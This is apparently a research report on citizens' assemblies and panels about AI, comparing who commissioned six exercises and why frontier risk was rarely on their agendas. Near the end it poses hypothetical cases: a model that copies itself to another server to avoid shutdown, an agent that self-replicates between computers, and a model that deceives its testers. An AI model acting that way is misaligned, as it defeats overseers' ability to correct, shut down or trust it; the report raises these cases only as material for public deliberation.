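More respondents worried about uncontrollable AI than about biased decisions. Asked also to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, they gave 36.4% of their choices to protecting privacy and 21.3% to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, which was almost level with ethical guidelines and transparency. Only about 10% of those invited responded, so these figures may not represent the whole region, but they do describe the group from which the members came.

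No proposal deals with loss of control, weapons or extinction. The closest passage is in the preamble, which the organisers compiled from members' spontaneous remarks at the end. Under the phrase "AI, good servant, bad master", members called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, though nobody turned this into a proposal. Such limits could cover systems that people can't correct, but they could equally cover bank software that refuses loans.

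The concern about control of AI may have disappeared as members narrowed their list. They had eight clusters of issues after the first weekend and reduced them to five by merging some and setting one aside as a separate theme. The EPFL AI Center doesn't name that theme, so it may or may not have been control of AI.

The choice of speakers is another possible reason. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the Center, introduced the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it needs, and Swiss work on open models. Two members of the Swiss parliament discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss organisation that promotes science and technology in politics. These sessions gave members more reason to think about Switzerland's place in AI than about systems escaping control.

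In one proposal, members asked policymakers for lasting funding for AI research and gave EPFL, the assembly's organiser, as an example of where the money could go. They rated the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but that score can't rule out an influence they didn't notice. They may well have reached their view on funding independently, since 57% of survey respondents already trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies.

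### A university that fixed the subjects

A university can choose almost any subject, but Cambridge's ai@cam gave participants in its 2024 dialogues a fairly narrow one. ai@cam commissioned the dialogues with the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public so that public opinions could inform its policy work while a new government drew up its AI plans. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) describes two one-day workshops, with 21 people in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge. Hopkins Van Mil, the research agency where all three work, designed and ran the workshops.

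Each participant received £180. Beforehand, they watched a short introduction to AI and videos in which the specialists described their research. Small groups then discussed health, education, crime and policing, or energy and net zero. The organisers gave each group a list of current problems drawn from the Labour Party's manifesto and policy papers. Participants could add problems they thought were missing before choosing one or two to discuss. At least one AI specialist joined every group.

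Many participants worried about job losses in the opening discussion. Harris and colleagues write that the focus on public services, with their heavy workloads and staff shortages, then shifted the conversation away from this concern. People discussing overworked nurses naturally ask how AI could help them. This shift is direct evidence that an agenda can displace a concern participants had raised themselves, and a university with no regulatory duties set this agenda. It could have displaced a worry about loss of control in the same way.

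Participants raised privacy and bias even when the sponsor wasn't a regulator. They disliked the idea of having their health constantly monitored, and worried about facial recognition that relied on biased data. They wanted people to make the decisions in criminal justice, and they wanted independent regulators that included members of the public. The main findings don't include loss of control over AI, mass-casualty misuse or extinction.

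ai@cam was freer than a data regulator to choose its subject, but this had little effect on the discussion because ai@cam didn't ask a wider question. It chose hospitals and policing, and participants raised the present harms that people usually associate with AI in those settings. A health service or police force could have received much the same answers.

### A people's panel beside the Bletchley summit

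In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government's objectives included finding ways for individual organisations to make frontier AI safer, and identifying where countries could work together on research such as evaluating what models can do. A separate programme of talks, the AI Fringe, took place in London the same week and covered a broader set of issues, such as work and democracy.

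Connected by Data organised a panel to follow both events. The Mozilla Foundation was the main funder, with support from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Kavli Centre and a Cambridge research programme. The Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, was to select 12 people to attend Fringe events and give their verdict on AI (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI*). Eleven took part, and Hopkins Van Mil facilitated.

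The organisers put the project together in six weeks. Over four days, members listened to talks, tried generative AI tools and questioned experts. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes the Thursday. Members attended a session on AI and work, then watched a recording of the summit's closing plenary, at which working groups had reported their conclusions. They later met an official from the science department, a director from the philanthropic organisation Luminate, an academic from RAi UK and a researcher on the future of work. The day ended with a talk on protecting democratic institutions.

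On the last morning the panel reviewed how well the summit and the Fringe had represented the public's concerns. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists what members were glad to hear and what they wanted more of. They were glad that the summit declaration recognised the importance of AI safety, and that there had been comparisons with safety in the nuclear and airline industries. They wanted to hear more about:

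- AI and the climate
- the power that technologists hold
- harms that AI was already causing, particularly through social media
- practical safety systems for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction
- how to involve citizens in decisions.

Civil society groups often criticised the summit for concentrating on frontier risk at the expense of present harms. The panel agreed that present harms needed more attention, but it also wanted more practical work on catastrophic ones. Its request about weapons of mass destruction is the clearest reference to frontier risk in any of the six exercises. The request fits poorly with the claim about commissioners, because the organiser campaigns largely on data and has no frontier-risk remit. The panel more likely raised the subject because it had been following the summit, which had spent two days discussing it.

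The panel's seven recommendations didn't include the request. Members asked for a global governing body for AI, a British system that put citizens at the heart of decisions, public education, help for workers, a continuing national conversation, AI that serves human needs, and more transparency. As an example of transparency, they suggested a kind of flight recorder for AI models, which would protect trade secrets but let investigators see what had happened when something went wrong. Regulators could use the recorder or the global body to deal with frontier risk, but the panel didn't link either to it.

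Frontier risk was even less prominent in the later public account. The panel's chapter in an AI Fringe report edited by Connected by Data lists the main challenges as trust, education, social media, work and regulation. Members also thought AI should not deepen inequality, discriminate through profiling, abuse personal data, or replace human contact where human contact is better, and these "red lines" resemble a data regulator's agenda.

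The way the sessions were run may have influenced what participants discussed. One facilitator observed that some participants became less afraid and more positive about AI as they moved "beyond the hype" to its everyday effects. Focusing on everyday effects is a reasonable way to teach people who started out knowing little about AI, but treating the rest as hype implies that larger fears are exaggerated. Someone worried about frontier risk would object that the organisers had prejudged the issue.

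Companies at the Fringe made a similar assumption more openly. In the same report, a chapter summarising industry partners' discussions accepts that existential risks deserve consideration but places them outside the public's "sphere of influence". It advises the government to prioritise people's concerns about present-day AI. The panel is a small counterexample, because after a few days eleven members of the public thought they should hear more about safety systems against mass destruction.

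### Companies asked about chatbots

In 2023 the technology company Meta, which was building AI assistants for its apps, commissioned a forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing material, met online in small groups and put questions to experts. They answered the same survey before and after the forum so that the researchers could measure how their opinions changed.

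Meta asked participants in its forum how chatbots should advise and interact with people. Majorities thought a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations, and could behave like a human, if users knew about it. The question about past conversations concerns privacy, and Meta had a product reason to ask it, just as the British data regulator had guidance to write when it asked about explanations. Frontier risk was not among the forum's main findings, and participants had little reason to raise it in response to the questions Meta asked.

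In the same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help choose the rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that had the most support. Participants didn't hear evidence or discuss the statements together, so the exercise was not a mini-public and is not in the comparison table.

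Anthropic's exercise is still relevant because the company had written a good deal about catastrophic risks from AI, but it asked about the behaviour of a chatbot, presumably because it could use the answers directly in training. This suggests that a commissioner's interests alone don't determine the subject, and it fits the explanation that commissioners pay for answers they can use.

### Intelligence agencies and intrusion

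A sponsor concerned with national security is probably the best contrast with a data protection regulator. One British example is the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute in London. For *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (2025), Powell, Oswald and Janjeva combined a citizens' panel with a survey on how the police and intelligence agencies process data, including with AI. The panel had 33 members, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, and the Institute again used Hopkins Van Mil.

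The polling company Savanta interviewed 3,035 adults in late 2024 and a further 519 people aged 18 to 24. Savanta's *Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security* (2025) names the Alan Turing Institute as the client, but that does not show where the Institute got the money for the survey.

The Alan Turing Institute has close links with the security services. CETaS, which has a mission to strengthen British security, sits in the Institute's defence and national security directorate. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the Institute and MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had made their collaboration public. Two other intelligence bodies, GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, commissioned a different CETaS report, on AI in intelligence analysis, according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges UK Government to use AI tools for security*.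 None of this proves that an agency paid for the study of public attitudes, so it is safest to describe the commissioner as a research institute with a security mission.

A data protection regulator would have found the results familiar. Powell and colleagues found strong overall support for processing data to protect national security, though support was weaker among young and vulnerable adults. People didn't regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing. They cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy, and they made strong oversight a top priority in every context. Only one person in ten supported predictive tools, and most people opposed sharing the data with political parties or companies.

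The study focused on intrusion because it was about agencies using AI as a tool. An intelligence agency mostly affects ordinary people by collecting and analysing information about them. If software lets it examine a million people's messages instead of the thousand its analysts could once read, the agency may catch more terrorists, but it also intrudes on many more innocent people. The study's title refers to "human and machine intrusion", so the researchers had made intrusion the subject from the start.

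British law takes the same approach. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency that wants to intercept communications or obtain similar data must show that this is necessary and that it is proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the use of these powers. In the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024*, IPCO says it will examine AI tools that help agencies apply for powers, carry out authorised activity, analyse the data, or decide how to keep, share and delete it. It is particularly interested in whether AI increases the scale, speed or depth of intrusion.

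Privacy also governs how the law treats the agencies' training of AI models. Since 2024 they have been able to use a lighter procedure for large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The government's draft code suggested that an agency's plan to build and test machine learning models with a dataset might be relevant to whether the dataset qualified. IPCO accepted that the purpose mattered but warned that it could count against the dataset qualifying, depending on what the model was for. Officials were debating how much privacy people could expect in the training data, and the test doesn't address whether the resulting model might be dangerous.

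The researchers and the overseers also know each other. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023), by Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, had already examined how to assess the proportionality of automated analysis. Janjeva and Oswald went on to write the study of public attitudes with Powell, while Calder chairs the panel that advises IPCO on technology. The panel's legal duties include advising on how to use investigatory powers with less interference in people's privacy. Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, chaired the discussion at which the researchers presented their results. These links help to explain why the study asked about proportionality and oversight, though they don't make its findings wrong.

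*Developing the Citizen Summit Method*, a European study of citizens' views on digital surveillance technologies, discusses the common idea that people accept surveillance if they think the security benefits outweigh the risks to privacy. It also notes critics' objection that this idea treats privacy and security as abstract quantities and ignores the institutions people are dealing with. Privacy is central to both the idea and the objection, even though the subject is security.

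A security remit is different from a frontier-risk remit. A body with a security remit protects a country from threats such as terrorism and espionage, or supervises those who do. A body with a frontier-risk remit would study the dangers of the most capable AI systems, including those that nobody intends to use as weapons. Both remits cover the risk that a terrorist might use AI to make a pathogen. Only the security remit covers an agency using ordinary software to search phone records, and only the frontier-risk remit covers a company losing control of a model it built for office work.

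The CETaS study is therefore too close to data protection to be a good comparison. It asked what intelligence agencies may do with people's data, and the British data regulator asks the same question about organisations. Oversight overlaps too, since telecommunications companies must report some breaches to both IPCO and the data regulator. A fairer test would have a security body ask about AI as a threat, for example what the government should do to stop people using advanced models to plan a biological attack. If participants still spent most of their time on privacy, the sponsor's remit would seem much less important.

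### Comparing the six cases

The table shows how close each exercise's results came to frontier risk. A dash means the organisers' accounts don't identify a funder.

| Exercise | Commissioner | Funder | Participants | Question or subject | Closest approach to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Belgian EU presidency | – | 60, over three weekends | A European vision for AI; members chose the topics | Basic rules for AI in armed conflict |
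| Swiss assembly, 2025 | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | EPFL AI Center and Stiftung Mercator Schweiz | 40, over four days | AI in general; members chose the issues | Limits on autonomous decisions, in the preamble |
| Cambridge and Liverpool dialogues, 2024 | ai@cam, with the Kavli Centre | – | 40, for one day | AI in four areas of public policy | None in the main findings |
| People's Panel, 2023 | Connected by Data | Mozilla Foundation and others | 11, over four days | A verdict on AI after following the Fringe and summit | Safety systems for AI as a weapon of mass destruction, outside the recommendations |
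| Meta forum, 2023 | Meta | Meta | 1,545, online | How chatbots should advise and interact with people | None in the main findings |
| CETaS panel, 2024–25 | Alan Turing Institute | – | 33, plus a survey | How police and intelligence agencies process data | None in the main findings |

The Belgian entry is a borderline case because rules for armed conflict could cover only the AI systems armies already use, or could also cover autonomous weapons that kill on a very large scale. None of the six exercises had extinction among its main results.

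The count of twelve AI mini-publics already includes two of these exercises, and the Belgian panel and the People's Panel also meet its conditions. Adding both panels would reduce the share commissioned by regulators and public services from 4 of 12 to 4 of 14, or 29%. It would also resolve the uncertainty about the Belgian entry in Mehr Demokratie's list, which was generously counted as possibly belonging to a health body.

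Participants' freedom to set the agenda seems to affect what they discuss more than the type of commissioner does. In Belgium and Switzerland, where members chose the topics, they spent much of their time on work, education and the power of foreign companies. Participants given a fixed question about public services, chatbots or intelligence data gave answers about privacy, fairness, transparency and human oversight. Commissioners with narrow remits are more likely to fix the question, so remit could still influence the discussion indirectly. But ai@cam and Meta also fixed their questions, though no statute restricted them.

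An open agenda did not guarantee proposals about frontier risk, however. Swiss members came from a group in which 63% were very worried about uncontrollable AI, but they made no proposal about it. The People's Panel asked for safety systems after a week in which ministers and companies had publicly discussed frontier risk. This suggests that participants need somebody to explain the subject and connect it to a decision, although one panel of eleven people is weak evidence for this.

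### How much the comparison can prove

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the commissioner. They took place in different countries between 2023 and 2025 and lasted from one day to three weekends. Some organisers selected participants by lottery, while others used recruitment agencies. The two exercises with the most open agendas were both in continental Europe, where different traditions of deliberation might explain the difference.

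The numbers are also very small. Suppose the Belgian and People's Panel references to weapons both count as frontier risk, and none of the four mini-publics from regulators and public services in the earlier count made any such reference. Two references distributed at random among the ten cases would both fall among the six discussed here one time in three. So even this favourable reading is compatible with the commissioner making no difference.

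The People's Panel and the ai@cam dialogues are the best-matched pair. Hopkins Van Mil facilitated both, the Kavli Centre supported both, and they took place in England ten months apart. Neither organiser was a regulator or a public service. The People's Panel followed a week of debate around an AI safety summit and asked about weapons of mass destruction. The ai@cam participants worked from lists of problems in public services and talked about paperwork, policing and privacy. This suggests that the agenda and speakers caused the difference, though the People's Panel also lasted four days, while the ai@cam participants had only one.

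Accounts of what happened inside a single exercise are more convincing than comparisons between exercises. The facilitators in Liverpool and Cambridge heard people raise job losses, then saw the conversation move elsewhere because of the agenda. The Belgian members explained why they avoided defence. Neither account shows how often the same thing happens in other exercises, but each identifies a cause that wouldn't appear in a table of commissioners and subjects.

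An experiment could give stronger evidence of how the commissioner affects what people discuss. A contractor would recruit one pool of people, divide them into groups at random, and give each group a question from a different kind of commissioner, with the same facilitators and the same amount of time. Some groups would hear the same question under a different commissioner's name, to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the question. This need not be expensive. The ai@cam workshops already split participants among tables with different subjects, and one more table could have discussed AI systems that people cannot switch off.

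## Research on sponsor influence, timing and public concern

Most researchers who study mini-publics agree that commissioners usually choose the question. There is less evidence that commissioners control the conclusions, since members often criticise the material organisers give them. Timing, public concern and practicality also each account for part of the focus on present harms, but none explains well why mini-publics held since 2023 have so rarely dealt with frontier risk.

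### Who sets the question

Climate Assembly UK, though about climate policy, is one of the clearest examples of a commissioner shaping an agenda. Six House of Commons committees commissioned the assembly, which in 2020 asked 108 people how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Involve, a public participation organisation, ran it. For *The Scope of Climate Assemblies*, Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021) surveyed the members, observed the sessions and interviewed members, MPs and officials. They report that the committees told Involve which topics mattered most to them, such as travel and the home, and which to cut back if time ran short, including freight transport, direct industrial emissions and emissions from making imported goods.

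Some members later asked why the assembly hadn't covered freight. When members pointed out such gaps, the lead facilitators often blamed a lack of time. Time was short, but the committees had already decided which topics to leave out. No similar list of omitted topics is known for an AI mini-public. A list that included loss of control would be strong evidence that the commissioner had kept frontier risk off the agenda.

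Elstub and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies and concluded that agendas typically reflect the commissioner's priorities. Unegbu and Dupont (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, note that an uncertain legal status often leaves mini-publics open to manipulation by the bodies that commission them. The point is background to their review of 75 studies on making mini-publics permanent, and they did not count how often manipulation happens.

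Officials can keep some influence even when citizens have formal control of the question. In the German-speaking Community of Belgium (Ostbelgien), a council of 24 former assembly members has set the questions for new assemblies since 2019. For *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, Junius (2025) interviewed 17 people involved, including four council members and an employee of the parliamentary administration. One council member said they often followed the parliament's secretariat, which had more experience. The secretariat also drew up the list of experts, and the council had always accepted it.

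Junius found no sign of bad intentions. Council members met once a month for a small payment and were glad of the help. Participants could also object, and the organisers replaced one facilitator after complaints that he steered the discussion too much. But Junius relied on volunteers' accounts of how the system might go wrong, and those accounts can't show how much the secretariat changed the questions.

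A politician with enough leverage can also put a difficult subject on the agenda, even if the government might have preferred to avoid it. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) recounts how an independent member of Ireland's parliament agreed to support a minority government only if a citizens' assembly considered abortion. Nothing in the records of the AI cases suggests that anyone bargained in this way to get frontier risk on the agenda.

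Thompson (2025), in *Agency, Institutional Design and Deliberative Mini-Publics*, studied 14 Australian mini-publics and found that advocates of mini-publics had a major impact on design and outcomes where they took part. The commissioner's politics may also affect quality. Ramis-Moyano, in *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?*, describes left-of-centre parties as more likely to run higher-quality processes. These findings concern how well organisers run a mini-public more than which subject it covers, so they support the payer explanation only indirectly.

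### Inherited questions and the EU technology panels

Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the major weakness of citizens' assemblies is their dependence on sponsors and organising committees, who select the experts, set priorities and control the pace. Assemblies therefore "inherit pre-framed questions" and treat them almost like mathematical problems to solve.

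Revel and Pénigaud compare assemblies with a tool they propose, in which a language model would help people develop their opinions and then summarise what a large group thinks. They list this tool as having no framing, which is too optimistic because somebody would still have to choose the opening question and the model, and the model's prompts could steer people. Their criticism of assemblies comes from political theory, not new data, but it fits the AI cases, where commissioners usually fixed the question before members met.

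*Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) draws on the pair's attendance at every session of both the 2024 Belgian AI panel and the European Commission's 2023 panel on virtual worlds. Missions Publiques, a citizen participation consultancy, organised both panels with partners. It had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the subject.

The Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends and asked them what vision, principles and actions should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". That question left no obvious place to ask whether to develop virtual worlds at all. Commission staff provided the largest share of the expert input, followed by academics, then company representatives and consultants. The organisers invited a director from the car maker Renault and played a promotional video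 about the company's use of the technology, without offering a critical view.

The panel made 23 recommendations. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation, development and the EU labour market, and only one mentioned binding legislation. Petit and Oleart consider this emphasis close to the EU's existing plans.

The researchers also found limits on the Belgian panel's agenda, even though its members chose their own topics. The organisers took the development of AI for granted and stressed that Europe was behind the United States and China. Members were highly critical of AI in the early sessions, so the organisers changed the mix of speakers for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. When a participant pointed out that a discussion of AI in war had left out Israel, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else.

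Petit and Oleart call the panels "citizenwashing", meaning that the panels made policies already influenced by large technology companies appear to have public support. Their observations are more convincing than this conclusion. They recorded specific decisions by organisers that a final report would probably omit, but they had no similar panel with different speakers for comparison, so they can't show that members would otherwise have opposed investment in AI. They also favour a larger role for parties, unions and campaign groups, and in Belgium they could follow only the French-speaking working groups.

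The two panels complicate the claim about present harms, because the organisers' framing seems to have steered members towards economic competition rather than privacy or bias. Sponsors can evidently narrow a discussion to topics other than present harms. The panels also assumed that AI development would continue, which matters for frontier risk because people worried about loss of control often propose delaying or stopping development.

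Even these critics were thinking mainly of present harms. Petit and Oleart's list of missing voices included trade unions and experts on data rights, labour and digital justice, but nobody who works on frontier risk. People who object to a sponsor's agenda may share its assumptions about which risks are worth discussing.

### How far members resist framing

Several studies suggest that people who deliberate are not easily led. Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012), in *Framing for Democracy*, held eight forums on immigration with 76 American students. Half the groups received a guide that presented the issue as a conflict between two sides, while the rest received one that gave the advantages and drawbacks of three approaches. The same moderator ran every forum, intervened little and didn't know the purpose of the research.

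All the groups with the adversarial guide spent a lot of time reacting to its framing, which students with no experience of deliberation also disliked. So people can notice a slanted frame and object to it. But their objections left less time to discuss immigration, and none of the groups could change the subject. The study was small, and students may be unusually willing to criticise a handout.

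In *Framing and Deliberation*, Druckman and Nelson (2003) tested whether conversation weakens the effect of framing on opinions about campaign finance. The effect disappeared when people talked in groups whose members had read conflicting frames, but survived when everyone in the group had read the same one. This is encouraging for mini-publics whose witnesses disagree, but less so for those whose witnesses all take the same starting point, such as a jury that hears three specialists in health data and no one else.

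Real mini-publics also disagree with their commissioners. In 2021 Finland's environment ministry asked a citizens' jury of 33 people to comment on the fairness and efficiency of 14 proposed climate measures. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025) report in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* that the jurors criticised some measures and added a few proposals of their own. Several of the jury's arguments appeared in the government's plan.

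Himmelroos and colleagues then used the jury in a survey experiment with 2,992 responses. Some respondents read that the ministry had organised the jury, and others that university researchers had organised it for the ministry. This made no significant difference to how much respondents trusted the jury. Reading one of the jury's recommendations increased trust, but only by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The experiment was a fairly weak test of the organiser's influence because both versions named the ministry. It also measured trust among people who were not on the jury. No published experiment appears to have varied the commissioner's name and recorded what members of a mini-public then discussed.

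Members can therefore think independently about a question they did not choose, so evidence of their independence doesn't refute the claim that the sponsor chose the subject. The framing studies varied how researchers presented an issue, but everyone in them discussed the issue the researchers had picked. The Finnish jurors could say that the government shouldn't artificially raise food prices, but the ministry had decided that they would discuss food, housing and traffic. Jurors in the British data regulator's 2019 exercise could reject explanations of AI decisions, but they had no option to leave the decisions to a person.

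Members occasionally widen the subject when the rules allow it. Ireland's Constitutional Convention, which met between 2012 and 2014, was allowed to add to the government's list of topics, and its members added parliamentary reform and economic, social and cultural rights. The politicians who sat alongside the citizens may have helped them use this power. Members in Snohomish County had no such permission, and their environmental recommendations went into an appendix.

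An agenda can also change less formally. In *Agenda-setting in deliberative forums*, Lang (2009) examined expert influence and members' independence in British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform. According to Elstub and colleagues, she found that formal and informal agenda-setting ran in parallel. The official question therefore doesn't fully show what members discussed, though it usually determines which conclusions the commissioner has to answer.

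Elstub and colleagues propose a compromise in which the commissioner sets a broad policy area and the members choose the specific question after some initial learning. For example, a security ministry could ask about AI and public safety and let members decide whether to focus on fraud, policing or loss of control over AI. The members' choice would still depend on the speakers they heard first.

### Timing

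The focus on present harms might reflect when the mini-publics took place. Before late 2022, few people outside specialist circles discussed losing control of AI. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a short statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If timing was the main reason for the neglect of frontier risk, mini-publics should have started to receive questions about it after that, whoever commissioned them. We would expect this change only where the commissioner's remit covers the subject if the main reason was who paid.

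Timing is a good explanation for why the four cases in the count that came before ChatGPT included no questions about frontier risk. But the other eight included none either, and they all reported in 2024 or later.

This explanation fits the Belgian panel particularly poorly, because the panel began less than four months after the Bletchley summit. Its organisers gave members a list of books and films about AI. The list included *The Coming Wave*, in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argues that containing powerful technologies is an urgent problem, and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills members of the crew. Members could have encountered the idea of losing control of AI in these works, but it was not among the panel's themes.

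Institutions may need longer than a year or two to react. A commissioner has to hear about a risk, take it seriously, find money and hire a contractor. This delay could explain the topics of the 2024 mini-publics, but it is a less persuasive explanation for those of 2026, three years after the statement. If the timing explanation is right and the lag is longer still, questions about frontier risk should become common over the next few years, even among commissioners with no special responsibility for it.

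### Public concern

Commissioners may ask about privacy and bias because the public worries about them. If so, commissioners of every kind should choose similar subjects, and members who can choose their own subjects should concentrate on present harms. If sponsor influence explains the choice instead, subjects should differ between commissioners even when the public's worries are the same.

The best evidence for the public concern explanation comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Commissioners who wanted to address the public's main worries would therefore have good reason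 to choose present harms as a topic.

In the survey before the Swiss assembly in 2025, respondents worried about uncontrollable AI almost as much as about loss of privacy. When they had to choose priorities for policy, however, privacy came well ahead, and uncontrolled AI received only about a fifth of the choices.

These answers differ partly because the survey questions took different forms. People can be very concerned about ten things at once, but when they can pick only a few priorities, they have to decide what matters most. A commissioner with one question and a few days has to make a similar choice, so the figures on priorities are probably the better guide. They suggest that public concern can explain why privacy gets more attention than loss of control.

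The priorities in the Swiss survey don't explain why none of the twelve mini-publics in the count was asked about loss of control over AI. If their questions had followed those priorities in proportion, two or three of the twelve would have included it. This is only a rough guide, because just one of the twelve was Swiss and few of those invited to the survey replied. But public concern would have to be much lower for zero to be the expected result.

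People's concerns also depend on what they have heard. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks. If a mini-public hears from no one about these risks, members' failure to raise them is weak evidence that they would think them unimportant. The headlines did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms, which suggests that witnesses could discuss catastrophic risks without making members less concerned about privacy. A commissioner would still have to divide the time between the two subjects.

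Public concern probably influences what members discuss more than it influences the question they are given. Members of the ai@cam dialogues raised privacy and bias without a regulator prompting them, as the public-concern explanation predicts. But members seldom write the question, so their concerns can affect it only if the commissioner learns of them beforehand and decides to act on them.

### Practicality

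A small group can settle a concrete question in a few days, while a broad question may leave people tired and confused. If practicality explains the focus on present harms, short deliberations should have narrow questions whoever pays, and narrow questions about frontier risk should be about as common as narrow questions about data. If the focus instead depends on who pays, narrow questions should stay within the commissioner's responsibilities.

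The Finnish jury shows how much a specific task helps. It met for three days, commented on all 14 measures and still had time for its own ideas. Climate Assembly UK met for six weekends, two more than planned, but struggled with its far broader question. The organisers split members into three groups with different topics for part of the process, and only one group voted on some of the recommendations. One member complained that the assembly's report attributed decisions to him on subjects he had heard no evidence about.

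Members of Climate Assembly UK also felt less influential as the work went on. Elstub and colleagues asked them to rate their influence over decisions from 1 (most) to 5 (least). The average went from 2.12 after the first weekend to 3.01 after the third, by which time the organisers had divided them into groups. By comparison, assemblies on electoral reform had six weekends for learning and another six for deliberation. A cautious contractor has good reason to advise a commissioner against asking a few dozen people about the future of AI in general.

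Deliberating on technologies that hardly exist yet brings further problems. On the second day of the virtual worlds panel, organisers asked members to imagine virtual worlds in 2050 and make collages of good and bad futures. Experts answered members' questions only at the end of that first weekend, while an improvisational theatre group gave comic answers to the same questions. One participant was still asking for a definition of the metaverse during the final weekend. Much of the confusion was the organisers' fault, and better teaching would have reduced it. But a jury on AI systems that escape human control would also have to understand something that most members had never encountered.

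These problems explain why commissioners prefer narrow questions, but they are a weaker explanation for why those questions are about present harms. A question about frontier risk could be just as concrete as the data regulator's choice between three imaginary systems. Suppose a company finds in testing that a new AI model sometimes copies itself to another server to avoid being shut down. Jurors could decide whether the company should release the model, release it only to approved users or keep it private until it has fixed the problem. They could hear from engineers, the company and its critics, and vote within a few days.

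The witnesses would probably disagree about how likely such behaviour was outside a test. That would make the jury harder to run than one on kidney matching, where the organisers could state how accurate each system was. But the organisers could vary the assumed risk in the same way and see whether the jurors changed their minds. The lack of ready-made materials and familiar witnesses may be a bigger obstacle, especially for contractors who have spent years working on data.

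Some short exercises have broad questions. The Swiss assembly considered AI in general over four days, and the Belgian panel did so over three weekends. Practical concerns may have discouraged their members from choosing loss of control as a topic, but their commissioners still asked a broad question.

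## Public institutions that could commission deliberation on frontier risk

Several public bodies now work on frontier risk and could pay for a mini-public about it. The British government is probably the best placed, because it has a specialist institute and several decisions to make in 2027. A committee of MPs would be more independent of AI companies. None of these bodies appears to have announced such a mini-public.

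A suitable commissioner should pass five tests:

- Its remit covers frontier risk.
- It can spend money on public engagement.
- It has a decision to make that the result could inform.
- It doesn't depend on AI developers.
- It can get evidence about the risk and show it to the members.

The companies that build the most capable models hold much of the information about them, so the public bodies that know most about frontier risk tend to rely on those companies' cooperation. This makes it hard for a public body to be both well informed and independent.

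### What to ask lay people

If engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new AI system will escape its developer's control within a year, other engineers can check the estimate. But whether the system's benefits justify that chance is a question of values, and an engineer has no better claim to answer it than a bus driver who would suffer the same consequences.

British safety regulators already use numerical risk limits. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive proposed that no large industrial plant should expose any member of the public to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000. Officials based the figure partly on risks people already ran, such as road accidents. A mini-public could have considered whether that comparison was fair, since people choose to travel by road but not to live near a reactor.

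In January 2026, the House of Lords discussed a similar precedent, Mary Warnock's inquiry of 1982 to 1984 into human fertilisation and embryology. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), one speaker praised the inquiry for settling what ought to happen and not merely what could. Warnock's committee recommended that researchers not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and Parliament later made this law. Biology helped suggest the limit but couldn't show that it was the right one. The government appointed the committee, so it wasn't a mini-public, but it answered the sort of question that a mini-public could.

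Lay panels are also well suited to setting limits on what officials may do in an emergency, as long as they discuss those limits beforehand. For example, the government might be able to stop an AI agent from copying itself between computers only by cutting off a cloud service that hospitals use. There would be no time to convene a panel then, but one could have decided a year earlier how long ministers may keep such a service offline without Parliament's approval, and what they must tell the public.

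A mini-public can also review an incident after it happens. In November 2026 the British government was investigating a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister said that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He asked the department for an expert-led review. Specialists with access to the computer logs should work out how the attackers got in, but lay people could later judge whether officials told benefit claimants soon enough and kept within the limits agreed in advance.

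Some questions are unsuitable for lay people at any stage. Members couldn't establish in a few weekends whether a model had deceived its testers, and the details might help somebody misuse it. But they could decide what should happen when specialists disagree. For example, they could choose between a rule that lets a company release a model unless someone proves it dangerous and a rule that makes the company prove it safe first. These rules will have very different results, and choosing between them requires little knowledge of how the model works.

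### The AI Security Institute and the Cabinet Office

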